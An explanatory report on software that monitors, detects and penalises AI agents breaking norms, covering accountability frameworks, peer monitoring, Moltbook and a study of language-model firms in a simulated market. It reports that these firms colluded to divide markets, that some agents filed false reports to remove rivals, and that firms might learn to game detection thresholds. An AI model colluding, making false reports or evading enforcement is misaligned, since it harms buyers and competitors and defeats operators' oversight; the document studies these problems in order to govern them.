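# Automated norm enforcement among AI agents: fairness, transparency and oversight

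## Norms and penalties among AI agents

Automated norm enforcement is the use of software to watch AI agents, judge which of them have broken a rule, and penalise those agents without a human deciding each case. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as trading, posting or calling other software. Many of today's agents run on a language model, a program that has learned to read and write from large amounts of text. A multi-agent system is a shared environment in which several agents act and affect one another, such as an online market or a social network. Each agent has an owner, the person or organisation it acts for, who gains or loses by its conduct. Agents with different owners often have conflicting goals.

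In a hypothetical online marketplace, 1,000 AI agents each sell goods for a different owner. Fifty of them make false claims about their products, such as that a watch is waterproof or that a charger passed a safety test. The marketplace runs software that can suspend a seller. A suspended agent can no longer pursue its goal, and its owner loses the income. Rival sellers gain its customers, so they profit from a suspension whether or not the seller deserved it. Buyers are affected third parties, people who neither own an agent nor run the system but are helped or harmed by what happens in it. False claims cost them money, and so does the loss of an honest seller. The operator is the organisation that runs the enforcement software and is responsible for it. Its income comes from both sellers and buyers.

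### Norms, sanctions and hard constraints

A norm is a rule about what agents in a system must, may or must not do, and agents are able to break it. The marketplace has a norm against false product claims. A sanction is a penalty that the system imposes for breaking a norm, such as a fine, a lower reputation, a restriction or removal. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) also uses the word for rewards, but this section uses it only for penalties.

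Unlike a penalty, a hard constraint is a technical limit that makes the forbidden act impossible. Researchers call its use regimentation. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) gives the example of self-driving cars on a road with a 15 km/h limit and a €10,000 fine for speeding. If the fine drops to €5, the norm stays the same but more cars have reason to break it. A device that held every car below 15 km/h would be a hard constraint, and the fine would be irrelevant.

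Designers cannot always use a hard constraint. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda, points out that software can refuse a forbidden command but cannot rule out a forbidden physical state. For example, a room may overheat even though no agent ordered it to. Similarly, the marketplace can reject any listing that lacks a certificate number, but no filter can guarantee that the watch is waterproof. Designers may also have reasons to leave a rule breakable.

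### Five steps from an act to a penalty

An accountability layer is software that records what agents do, detects violations, assigns responsibility, decides on sanctions and applies them. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) proposes one for large networks of agents. Software can do much of each step, though some steps are much harder than others.

Recording what agents do is mostly routine, because the marketplace already stores listings, messages and orders, and a digital signature can tie each one to the agent that sent it. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) describes a posting system in which the signature also counts as the agent's statement that the content obeys the norm. The weak point is identity, since an agent that can leave and return under another name escapes its record.

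To detect a violation, the layer compares the recorded act with the norm. Ordinary code is enough if the norm is a number, such as a price cap. A norm against deceptive claims needs a verifier, a program, often a language model, that judges whether a recorded act broke the norm. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, used a small language model for this in three simulated environments. It scored each agent's latest conduct as 0 (no violation), 0.5 (uncertain) or 1 (clear violation) and added a short justification. A more expensive model agreed with it on 81 to 89% of agents, and the small model tended to miss violations rather than flag false ones. However, two models can agree and both be wrong, because a false claim may look ordinary in the record and neither model can test it, for example by putting a watch advertised as waterproof under water.

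Attribution means deciding who is responsible for a violation. This is easy when a single seller writes a single listing, but harder when a supplier's agent passes on a false specification and a third agent writes the advertisement from it. Software can give each party a responsibility score, a number for its share of the blame. Someone must first choose the formula, and different formulas divide the blame differently.

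The layer then determines what should happen next. Yan and colleagues illustrate this with a short program. An agent named Alice has three seconds to reach a goal. If it fails, the program creates a fine unless Alice is in an emergency, which is the only excuse the programmer included. A second agent, Bob, then has two seconds to apply the fine, and if Bob fails, the program orders Bob's removal. All this can happen in about five seconds.

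Applying a sanction may take only a single database change, so the important design choice is how to limit what the software can do. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) publish a machine-readable list of the states an agent can be in, such as active, warned, fined and suspended. It also lists every permitted move between them, including the ways back to good standing. The component that carries out penalties can make only those moves, and it logs each one.

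After the penalty, one component of Yan and colleagues' system checks whether the sanction changed behaviour, and another revises the norms. Accountability usually means something wider. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) adopts three phases from earlier scholarship: a party gives information about its conduct, the two sides debate it, and a judgment follows, which may include a sanction. The five steps collect information and end in a judgment, but they include no debate, so the seller has no chance to answer unless the operator adds one.

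### Central enforcement and enforcement by peers

In central enforcement, a single authority watches the agents and penalises them. In the marketplace, that authority would be the operator's software. In peer enforcement, the agents do some or all of this themselves, by watching and reporting one another or by imposing penalties. Yan and colleagues add self-enforcement, in which an agent holds itself to the norm. These approaches can also be mixed, for example by having sellers report each other and the operator's software decide whether to penalise them.

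Central monitoring can take a lot of resources in a large system, which is the main reason to use peers instead. But peers need an incentive to monitor. For a system in which agents post content, Alechina and colleagues designed a scheme that pays agents in tokens for checking posts. Posting costs one token. An agent that checks a post earns nothing if the post is fine. If it finds a violation, it earns tokens in inverse proportion to how common violations are. For example, if one post in twenty breaks the norm, finding a violation earns twenty tokens, so a check earns one token on average, enough for one post.

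This scheme can catch every violation when violations are accidental, but not when they are deliberate. If checkers caught every deliberate violation, no agent would attempt one. Checkers would then find nothing, earn nothing and stop checking, and agents would again benefit from breaking the norm. Alechina and colleagues prove that a designer can still make violations as rare as desired, but cannot eliminate them. In their simulations with 1,000 agents, the distribution of tokens quickly becomes stable.

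Their proof assumes that anyone can confirm a violation with almost no effort once a checker has found it. This is true more often for a copied photograph than for a claim about a watch. When confirmation is hard, a report can be false, and Ye and Steinhardt found that some agents in their simulations used false reports to get rid of competitors.

### From social laws to language-model agents

These ideas are older than language models. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues trace them to 1995, when Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed "social laws", constraints that a designer imposes on all agents to prevent coordination failures while leaving each agent free to make local choices. In the 2000s, research on normative multi-agent systems treated norms as explicit objects that a program could represent, reason about and enforce.

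Electronic institutions implemented this in working software. An electronic institution fixes the roles agents can take, the messages they can send and the sanctions for breaking the rules. It does not dictate how agents work internally, so agents from different makers can take part. A companion to the Bracale Syrnikov paper, also titled *Institutional AI* (2026), describes two of the tools. Designers specified the rules graphically in ISLANDER, and AMELI enforced them at runtime by mediating between agents and applying sanctions.

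Classic agent systems stated their norms formally, whereas language-model agents receive theirs in ordinary language. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) compares the two generations and finds that enforcement has also shifted, from punishing an act afterwards to guiding the model beforehand through training.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether written guidance is enough to prevent collusion. Pairs of language-model firms competed in a simulated market for two goods, where each firm could gain by leaving one good to the other. With no rule against this, 50% of 90 runs ended in severe collusion. A written prohibition in each firm's instructions did not reliably reduce that share. Under escalating warnings, fines and suspensions, the share fell to 5.6%. The main measure counted only the division of the market, so it could have missed firms that colluded by both holding back output.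 Even so, the result is evidence against relying on a written prohibition with no penalty behind it.

### Where agents of different owners already meet

Moltbook is a social network whose members are all AI agents. People connect an agent that runs on their own computer, and a human verifies each agent by email and a post on X. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the 40 days to March 9, 2026, with more than 120,000 agents on the site. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026, revised in October) covers over 4 million posts and about 185,000 active agents.

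Researchers disagree about whether these agents enforce norms on one another. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, found that posts containing instructions drew a higher share of cautioning replies than other posts. Their evidence is rather weak because they relied on keywords, so a word like "risky" could make a reply count as enforcement and a word like "use" could make a post count as an instruction. *MoltNet* (2026) examined 60 communities that were discussing a token-trading scheme but had not been invaded by it, and found complaints in 30. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no evidence of agents enforcing community norms, and only 1,084 of the 6.7 million comments had a downvote. The three findings are compatible if agents sometimes object in words but almost never penalize one another.

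The platform's own rules had a much larger effect. From February 8, the platform limited new agents to 3 posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours, and their average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. Zerhoudi and colleagues class this as a hard constraint, but new agents still averaged 3.57 posts on their first day. Unless the platform and the researchers counted the day differently, some agents exceeded the limit.

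Operators of shopping sites already decide which outside agents may enter. Goswami (2026) reported in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* that Amazon banned Muse, Meta's AI assistant, while the e-commerce company Shopify welcomed it. The split remained in November, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026). Goswami puts Amazon among the retailers that want to keep human visitors, to whom they can show advertisements and offer further purchases. An operator may therefore have commercial reasons to exclude an agent that are unrelated to the agent's conduct.

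eBay has used both a norm and a hard constraint. Its user agreement prohibits agents that place orders without human review, and Apetrei (2026), in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse*, reported that the site had also started to block some agents from browsing. For some weeks one person had received a daily summary of the site's watch listings from Muse. Then the agent could no longer retrieve the listings and reported a block. eBay's spokesperson declined to comment on whether the company had recently introduced new limits.

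Agents have also traded real goods with each other. In *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic gave 69 employees an agent and a $100 budget each. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking their owners for approval. In parallel runs, some people were represented by a weaker model and got worse prices. In one case, a broken bicycle sold for $38 instead of $65. Yet participants rated the weaker model's deals equally fair. The participants were volunteers from a single office, but the result is a reason not to treat an owner's satisfaction as proof of fair treatment. Anthropic wrote that policy and legal frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf do not yet exist.

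### Right and wrong suspensions

The marketplace's software will sometimes miss a false claim and sometimes suspend an honest seller. Suppose it suspends 45 of the 50 sellers that make false claims and 19 of the 950 that do not. The true positive rate is the share of violating agents that the software penalises, here 45/50, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of compliant agents that it penalises, here 19/950, or 2%.

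Ye and Steinhardt evaluate their mechanisms by the rates at which each one removes bad and good agents. Calculating either rate requires knowing which agents broke the norm. In the simulations the verifier's judgment settles this, but a real operator has no definitive answer to check against. When a seller is suspended, its owner, rivals and buyers know even less than the operator, and may see only that the seller has gone. What would make the suspension fair, and what would the operator have to disclose for anyone to know that it was?

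## How an accountability layer detects and penalises violations

Whether a suspension is fair depends partly on how the software decided on it. The accountability layer Alqithami proposed in 2025 is called the Adaptive Accountability Framework. A longer version of the work adds a detection rule, a theorem about how rare violations will become, and tens of thousands of simulated runs.

The agents in these simulations learn by reinforcement and are not language models. An agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually favours the actions that brought higher rewards. The framework's basic penalty is a deduction from this reward.

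### The event log

At each step, every agent sends a 40-byte record to the layer. The record holds the time, the agent's identity, its reward and two hashes, one of what the agent observed and one of what it did. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the underlying data changes. Servers combine the hashes in a tree whose top hash depends on all the records below it, and they sign this top hash every 256 steps. If someone later alters a record, it no longer matches the signed hash.

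The servers also estimate which events influenced which. They compare each new event with the eight most recent events that could have affected it, using a Granger test, which checks statistically whether earlier data help predict later data. When the test is positive, the servers add a link from the earlier event to the later one in the log. The framework calculates its responsibility scores from these links.

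Storage is not much of an obstacle. By the framework's own formula, 100 agents would produce about 6.6 gigabytes of records over a million steps. (The printed figure, 492 megabytes, is an arithmetic slip.)

Such a log can prove that nobody changed a record afterwards, but not that the record was accurate when it was made. Because the log stores hashes rather than content, an auditor still needs the original listing to see what a seller wrote. Alqithami modelled the cryptographic ledger as a plain log, so the simulations don't test the ledger's security. They show how the later steps perform when the record is trustworthy.

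### The drift detector

While a verifier judges one act at a time, the framework's detector monitors a number that describes the whole system and raises an alarm when that number drifts upwards. For example, it looks for collusion by measuring how closely any two agents' actions track each other, and for unfair allocation by measuring the inequality of rewards.

The detection rule is a version of the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. The software keeps a running total S, which starts at zero. At each step it updates the total:

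S ← max(0, S + Z − μ₀ − δ)

Z is the current reading, μ₀ is its normal level, and δ is a small allowance for random variation. The running total S rises when Z is above μ₀ + δ and falls when Z is below it, but never drops below zero. When S reaches a threshold h, the software raises an alarm and resets S to zero.

Suppose buyers in the marketplace normally return 2% of orders because the product did not match its description. The allowance is 0.5 percentage points and the threshold is 3 points. Over four days, buyers return 3%, 2%, 4% and 4.5% of orders. The running total is 0.5, 0, 1.5 and then 3.5 points, which triggers the alarm on the fourth day. A single day at 4.5% would have added only 2 points, too few to trigger it. The test is therefore good at catching a modest change that persists.

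The software also adjusts the threshold h, raising it a little after each alarm and lowering it a little after each step without one, so that alarms settle at a frequency the designer has chosen, such as 5% of steps. This makes the number of interventions predictable, but some alarms will occur even when every agent is complying.

An alarm shows the operator only that something has changed. A rise in returns could come from fifty dishonest sellers or from one faulty batch of watches. Because the test detects changes, it can also miss false claims that were already common when the designer set the normal level.

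### Penalties, patches and the human alert

After an alarm, the software adds up each agent's responsibility scores over the previous 25 steps and selects the agents with the highest totals. Its response to each selected agent depends on the agent's record and the suspected violation.

By default, the software penalises an agent by subtracting λ times its responsibility score from its reward at each of the next H steps, where λ is a penalty weight the designer sets. An agent that bears all the blame loses λ per step, and one that bears half loses λ/2.

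If an agent receives two penalties within 100 seconds, the software patches the agent's policy, which selects its actions. The patch is a small neural network that loads in about 12 milliseconds and blocks any output that would break the norm. When the alarm concerns collusion, the software can also throttle the communication links between the suspected agents, weakening a link more if the agents it connects have high scores.

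The system involves a person only if three separate alerts occur within 300 seconds. It then enters "yellow-flag mode", which freezes the agents' learning rates and displays a map of which agents influenced which, so that a human operator can intervene. The mode ends automatically once the violation rate falls below its average for the previous seven days, so it could end before anyone has looked at the map.

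Unlike the other measures, a forced patch is a hard constraint, which the software places on one agent at a time. It also requires access that most operators will not have. A marketplace can fine or suspend a seller's agent, but it cannot normally insert a neural network into a program running on the owner's computer or edit the reward from which another company's agent learns. The framework fits best where one organisation runs all the agents, or where owners have agreed to let the operator modify them.

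### The bound on long-run violations

Alqithami's theorem puts a ceiling on violations in the long run, provided that the penalties are large enough. The ceiling is

η* = αH / (λH − g_max)

where:

- η* is the highest long-run share of steps at which the norm is broken
- α is the target rate of false alarms
- H is the number of steps that a penalty lasts
- λ is the penalty weight
- g_max is the most that a violator can gain in one step.

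When α = 0.05, H = 25, λ = 0.2 and g_max = 1, the ceiling on the violation rate is αH/(λH − g_max) = 1.25/4, so violations should occur at no more than about 31% of steps. Doubling the penalty weight λ to 0.4 would lower the ceiling to about 14%.

The theorem requires only that λH, the total penalty over the window, exceed g_max, which is too weak to guarantee a meaningful ceiling. With λ = 0.05, the total penalty is 1.25, which satisfies the condition, but the ceiling is 1.25/0.25 = 5, or 500% of steps, so the theorem rules nothing out. For the ceiling to fall below one, λH must exceed g_max + αH, which here requires a penalty weight λ above 0.09. Alqithami's summary, that violations converge to a share below one whenever a violator loses more from intervention than it gains from violating, therefore does not follow from the theorem.

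The proof has a more serious gap. It relies on violators losing out while they are under a penalty, but a violator can gain up to g_max at each of the H steps and the total penalty is λH, so a loss is guaranteed only if λ is larger than g_max. In the worked example, λ is smaller than g_max, and an agent could gain 25 over the window and lose at most 5 in penalties, for a net gain of 20. An agent that shared the blame with others would be penalised even less. The 31% ceiling satisfies the theorem as stated, but the proof does not establish it.

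The formula also has no term for violations the detector misses. A detector that never raised an alarm would have a false alarm rate of zero, so the formula would give a ceiling of zero, even though no agent would ever receive a penalty.

A designer might want to work backwards from a chosen ceiling to the smallest penalty that achieves it. Alqithami prints this formula for the purpose:

λ_min = (g_max + αH) / (Hη*)

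For the ceiling in the example, 0.3125 before rounding, it gives 0.29. But a weight of 0.2 produced that ceiling, so the answer should be 0.2. The correct rearrangement is

λ_min = (g_max + αH/η*) / H

which gives (1 + 4)/25 = 0.2. An operator who used the printed formula would set penalties 44% higher than the bound requires, and any agent that the software flagged by mistake would pay the excess too.

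Because of these problems, the formula is only a rough guide to the design choices. Heavier penalties will probably reduce violations, but experiments are needed to measure by how much.

### What happened in the simulations

Alqithami tested the framework on two tasks. In the resource-sharing task, agents request units from a common pool, which could stand for electricity or network capacity, and an agent breaks the norm by requesting too much. In the public-goods task, agents decide how much to contribute to something that benefits everyone, and each has an incentive to contribute less than its share. The comparison agents learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, with no enforcement.

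The study comprised 87,480 runs across 324 combinations of settings, and the framework reduced violations in 96% of those combinations. The median relative reduction was 11.9%, which would lower a violation rate from 50% to about 44%. The median change in welfare, measured by the agents' average reward, was only 0.4%.

The framework helped in almost every case, but usually only slightly. In the main resource-sharing test, which had no deliberate attackers, violations still occurred in 41% to 63% of steps, depending on the number of agents. Violation rates were lower in the public-goods test, mostly because they started lower. With 50 agents, the rate there fell from 31% to 27%.

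These figures are much more modest than the earlier ones. In the 2025 conference paper, Alqithami wrote that the interventions prevented harmful collusion or hoarding in over 90% of the configurations tested. The larger study supports a weaker claim, that violations became somewhat less common in nearly all the configurations it tested.

Some runs included agents that began to misbehave deliberately at step 200. The median delay before an alarm was 71 steps, and the delay exceeded 177 steps in a quarter of cases. If each marketplace step lasted an hour, buyers would typically face about three days of false claims before the software reacted.

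The benefit also shrank as the system grew. In resource-sharing runs without attackers, the framework cut violations by 6.2% with 200 agents and by 1.5% with 500. When 5% of the agents were attackers, the cuts were 9.3% and 4.1%, respectively. No run had as many agents as the 1,000 sellers in the marketplace example, and the trend gives little reason to expect a large effect at that size.

Alqithami included a much simpler method, a "static guard" that blocks forbidden actions before they take effect. It eliminated violations. In the public-goods task with 50 agents, it produced higher welfare than the framework, at 1.56 against 1.34. This is a strong result for hard constraints, but only where software can recognise a forbidden action in advance.

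### Which part of the framework did the work

To find out which components mattered, Alqithami compared the full system with versions that lacked some of its parts (an ablation). The table gives the share of steps with a violation in the resource-sharing task.

| Version | 50 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full framework | 62.6% | 63.4% |
| Forced patches only | 62.7% | 63.0% |
| Reward penalties only | 75.4% | 70.8% |
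| Detection only, no intervention | 75.4% | 70.6% |
| Full framework without attribution | 75.4% | 70.6% |

Reward penalties alone had almost no effect. With 50 agents, the violation rate was the same as when the software only detected violations. Forced patches alone worked as well as the full framework. Removing attribution eliminated the benefit, presumably because the software could no longer choose which agents to patch.

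In the ablation, nearly all of the measured improvement came from a hard constraint on selected agents. The simulations are therefore weak evidence that sanctions work, although Alqithami concludes that local penalties are sufficient to achieve the system's overall goals. The simulations also do not confirm the theorem, which concerns penalties alone.

The design of the penalty may explain its failure. After flagging an agent, the software deducts the same amount from its reward at each of the next 25 steps, whether or not the agent now complies. A learning agent compares the rewards of different actions, and deducting the same amount from all of them does not change their ranking. The agent therefore has no immediate incentive to stop during those steps. The only deterrent is that further violations might trigger another alarm, and the agent may never learn that connection because its reward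 also varies for many other reasons.

### Fines in a simulated market

Penalties worked far better in the collusion experiment that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues published in January 2026, where the language-model firms could read why they had been fined and what would end the fines.

The experiment used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. A simplified version with made-up numbers shows why two firms might divide two goods between them. Suppose each unit of either good costs $40 to make, and the price of each good is $100 minus $1 for every unit of it produced. If both firms compete in both goods, each makes 20 units of each good, the price is $60, and each firm earns $800 a round. If each firm takes one good for itself, it makes 30 units, sells them at $70 and earns $900, while buyers pay $10 more per unit.

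In the experiment, each firm ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions to maximise its long-run profit. A firm could make up to 100 units a round. It saw the prices, quantities and profits from the last 30 rounds and kept written notes between rounds, but it could not send messages to its rival. Of the six pairings, three used the same model for both firms and three used two different models. Each pairing played 15 times under each of three conditions, for a total of 90 runs per condition.

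The first condition had no governance. In the second, each firm's instructions prohibited collusion, market division and artificial limits on output. The instructions included a warning that the firms' decisions might be monitored, but nothing happened to a firm that ignored the prohibition.

The third condition enforced public rules through the published list of states and permitted moves, which the researchers call a governance graph. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, checked the market data for four signs of collusion:

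- both firms changing output in the same direction at once
- the firms' outputs staying unusually similar for several rounds
- one firm dominating the supply of a good
- a firm concentrating on one good.

The researchers set the thresholds in advance and preferred missing some early collusion to penalising competitive behaviour. A firm that crossed them first received a warning without a fine. Continued signs of collusion led to fines of 35%, 75% and finally 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200. The last resort was a suspension, during which the firm could not produce anything. Two rounds of improved conduct earned a firm a credit that reduced its fine by one level.

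Every round, each firm received a notice with its own status, its rival's status and how to recover. In round 25 of a run with GPT-5 Mini, one firm received notice that it was paying 100% of its profits in penalties, had paid $3,028.20 so far and should diversify across both goods.

To measure collusion, the researchers compared the market with its competitive equilibrium, in which each firm's output is the best response to the other's. They then scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). A run counted as severe if, for example, a firm was more than 2.5 times as specialised as in the competitive equilibrium.

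| Result | No governance | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% of runs | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe collusion | 50.0% of runs | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written prohibition lowered the average score from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms ran on Grok-4 Fast, but the score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both ran on GPT-5 Mini. Enforcement lowered the score in all six pairings. Treating each pairing as one observation gives a p-value of 0.031, the lowest this test can produce with six pairings. No run in any condition scored 0, so enforcement did not restore full competition.

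The software issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it acted at least once in 81 of the 90 runs. The first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average. The published threat of penalties alone therefore rarely kept firms from triggering the detector. The software's decision rules also requested 244 suspensions that it did not impose because the signs of coordination had not lasted long enough.

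Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the effect with a deterrence condition, under which a firm has no incentive to collude if pS ≥ Δπ. Here Δπ is the extra profit from collusion, S is the firm's expected loss from sanctions once the software acts, and p is the probability that it acts. In the simplified market, dividing the goods earns each firm an extra $100 a round. The lowest fine would take 35% of a firm's $900 profit, or $315, so colluding would stop being worthwhile if the firm expected that fine in at least 32% of rounds. Unlike Alqithami's bound, this condition accounts for the chance that a violation goes undetected. The gains and losses must cover the same period, because a firm fined once after colluding for ten rounds has ten rounds of extra profit to offset the fine.

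The effect may be smaller than it appears. The detector used the same kinds of market data as the collusion score, so firms that learned to avoid fines would also tend to score well. Profits were 16% lower under enforcement than with no governance, but some of that difference came from the fines rather than from lower prices for buyers, so the drop does not establish that the market became more competitive.

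The comparison also gave enforcement an advantage, because the researchers tried several versions of the enforced rules before choosing one, whereas the prohibition was a single fixed text. They collected the final results in new runs after making their choice, which reduces the risk that they selected a lucky version. The models date from 2025 and are much weaker than those available in late 2026, which might be better at finding gaps in fixed thresholds. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn that firms could learn to game the rules, and call for tests with more firms and with open communication between them.

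The most important uncertainty is how much of the firms' improvement came from fines and how much from regular notices. The enforced rules brought fines, and also a notice every round that named the problem and recommended a remedy. The written prohibition provided neither. A fourth condition, with the same notices but no fines, would separate the two effects.

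## When a rule should be breakable

Fines and notices left some collusion in place, whereas the static guard in Alqithami's simulations eliminated violations. A designer might therefore aim for perfect enforcement, in which either a hard constraint prevents every violation or software detects and penalises every one. This is more feasible among AI agents than among people, because much of what agents do passes through software that the operator controls. Much of the evidence on whether it is desirable comes from human traffic law, where cameras have taken over some police work.

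### The case for perfect enforcement

The main argument for perfect enforcement is equal treatment. If the marketplace suspends every seller that makes a false claim, the operator cannot single out a small seller or spare a large one that pays more in fees. The legal scholar Elizabeth Joh has argued that the freedom to choose whom to punish lets police officers act on racial stereotypes. Officers also often use traffic stops as a pretext to look for evidence of other crimes, so automated traffic enforcement would remove many opportunities for abuse. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues acknowledge this advantage in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015), although they oppose perfect enforcement.

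Tolerated violations also hurt people. A buyer whose "waterproof" watch leaks has lost money even if the operator had a good reason for leniency. Consistent enforcement may prevent some of this harm by changing behaviour. *Speeding into the Future*, in the Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law, reports that Washington, D.C. issued over 580,000 speeding tickets by camera in 2013, while its police officers issued roughly 80,000. The article also cites a 2016 study in Montgomery County, Maryland, in which drivers were 62% less likely to exceed the limit by more than 10 mph on roads with speed cameras.

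Alqithami's resource-sharing test seems to support the same conclusion. The table gives the results for 50 agents, with inequality measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every agent receives the same amount and approaches 1 when one agent receives everything.

| Version | Steps with a violation | Average welfare | Inequality of allocations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accountability layer | 75.4% | 2.449 | 0.141 |
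| Full framework | 62.6% | 2.475 | 0.156 |
| Hard constraint (static guard) | 0% | 2.600 | 0.103 |

The hard constraint also produced the highest welfare and the lowest inequality with 10 agents and with 100.

However, the welfare gain comes only from how the simulation counts penalties. It deducts 0.2 from an agent's reward for each violation, even when the accountability layer is switched off. With no layer, the average deduction is 0.2 × 0.754 = 0.151, which reduces welfare from 2.600 to the 2.449 in the table. The same calculation gives 2.475 for the full framework. The agents evidently received the same average quantity in all three versions, and the hard constraint scored higher only because there were no violations to penalise. But the lower inequality reflects a real difference in how that quantity was distributed.

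The test also cannot show the value of exceptions, because it includes no situation in which breaking the rule does any good. An agent's reward is the quantity it receives minus any penalty, so a unit is worth the same to every agent at every moment. If the resource were electricity, for example, the test would not include an agent running a hospital during a power cut. A more informative test would give a few agents, at random times, an urgent need that made a large request worth much more to them. It could then compare the hard constraint with sanctions that the software can waive.

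### The case for leaving rules breakable

The argument against perfect enforcement rests on three premises:

1. People write rules on the assumption that enforcers will overlook some violations.
2. No rule writer can foresee every case.
3. Some violations prevent harm, or reveal that the rule itself is bad.

If these are true, an enforcer that blocks or punishes every violation of a rule will do harm that the rule's makers never intended. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples that are useful for testing them. In one, a driverless taxi breaks a 50 km/h limit because its passenger has a medical emergency. In the other, a social media platform bans explicit images and counts female nipples as explicit, so its automated moderator also acts against videos that teach women to examine their breasts for early signs of cancer.

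The premise about leniency fits traffic law well. Hartzog and colleagues argue that lawmakers expected enforcement to take time and money, so they wrote laws assuming that police would catch few offenders. Using data from a real commute, they found that software could issue over 500 speeding tickets for a one-hour trip. The police stationed at most two cars on that route on any given day, and often none. At a hypothetical $100 a ticket, the trip would cost the driver more than $50,000, which no legislature can have intended.

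But this premise is a weak reason to excuse the taxi, because it would equally excuse a taxi that was merely in a hurry. It is an even weaker reason to excuse the video, because a platform that moderates by software writes its rules knowing that software will apply them, and can choose its penalties accordingly. The same is true of a marketplace for AI agents. The premise gives good reason to revise an old rule before automating it, but little reason to let violations of a new one go unpunished.

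Both examples are easy to foresee, but exemptions for them are hard to apply. Many crimes already allow a necessity defence, which excuses an act that prevented a more serious harm, and rushing someone to hospital is a standard case. A platform could exempt medical videos in one sentence. But the taxi has to assess how ill the passenger is, whether the road is clear and whether arriving sooner will help, and no programmer can list every combination in advance. Some failures are also too odd for anyone to anticipate. Hartzog and colleagues imagine a robotic car that drives at 15 mph on a freeway because a repair crew forgot to remove an electronic construction-zone sign.

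Slavkovik and colleagues accept that designers can write a complete set of constraints for a small, controlled environment. Alqithami's simulation is such an environment, but a market open to any owner's agent is not, so designers cannot write a complete set for it.

Whether breaking a rule is useful depends on the facts. Over 5 km, driving at 70 km/h instead of 50 saves a taxi about 1 minute and 43 seconds. That could matter a great deal to a passenger in cardiac arrest but hardly at all to one with a broken wrist, and the extra speed endangers pedestrians in both cases. The taxi deserves an exception only if someone can check these facts.

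In the video case, by contrast, breaking the rule helps because people see it happen. Activists post the prohibited images openly, the platform bans them, and other users find out why on other sites. If the platform does not lift the bans, it may eventually lose advertising revenue. An upload filter would stop each image before anyone saw it, so the operator would have less reason to notice that its rule was blocking health information. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, made a similar point at a 2013 conference. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), he considered perfect prevention even more problematic than perfect enforcement.

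The activists only need to be able to break the rule, because their protest can succeed even if the platform bans them. The taxi also needs an enforcer that can waive the fine.

Some hard constraints are still reasonable. A marketplace can make it impossible for an agent to withdraw money from another owner's account, because software can recognise the act in advance and it is hard to think of an emergency that would justify it. But Slavkovik and colleagues warn that designers are tempted to replace norms with hard constraints simply because activities are easier to constrain online. They argue that doing so can violate basic rights and make society less safe when people share the environment.

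### Deliberate inefficiency

Hartzog and colleagues propose deliberately keeping law enforcement partly inefficient. They divide it into surveillance, analysis and action, and recommend that whoever automates one stage preserve human work in another. In Modesto, California, for example, red-light cameras flagged about 40 cars a day, and a police officer checked each case before approving a ticket. The officer rejected about 20% of the cases, for reasons such as a photograph too poor to identify the driver. An Iowa City ordinance went further and banned automated traffic enforcement unless an officer witnesses the violation and issues the ticket in person.

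The taxi with a sick passenger benefits when a reviewer looks at the circumstances. Inefficiency alone would not help it, because an operator that overlooked half of all violations at random would be just as likely to excuse a taxi in a hurry. In Modesto, reviewing the circumstances took one officer a few hours a day. The operator of a market with 1,000 sellers could probably review suspensions with the same care, but not every small fine if agents trade every few seconds.

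### Four kinds of disobedience

Slavkovik and colleagues try to build some of the reviewer's distinctions into the enforcement system. They define disobedience as an intentional violation and divide it into four kinds, based on the reason the agent gives, whether it hides the violation, and whether it accepts the sanction.

| Kind | Example | Reason given | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | A taxi speeds on an empty road to arrive sooner | No valid justification | Sanction the agent and review the monitoring |
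| Norm exception | A taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency | A justification | Record the violation and waive the sanction |
| Civil disobedience | An activist openly posts a prohibited image and accepts a ban | An explanation of why the rule should change | Sanction the agent and record the protest for a review of the rule |
| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to show off being able to afford the fines | None | Sanction the agent, ignore it when reviewing the rule, and consider changing the sanction |

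An agent that breaks a rule it did not know about may have an excuse, and the usual response is a milder sanction or clearer information about the rule.

The system handles each case in three stages, called monitor, classify and respond. Suppose the taxi with the sick passenger drives at 70 km/h. In the monitoring stage, the software opens a case, works out which norms applied, and finds that the taxi broke the speed limit. If information is missing or inconsistent, it tries to resolve the problem before going on. It then checks the taxi's justification, which must at least be relevant to the violation, consistent with the taxi's account, and not contradicted by reliable evidence. If the operator's policy allows a waiver for medical emergencies, the software records both the violation and the waiver of the sanction.

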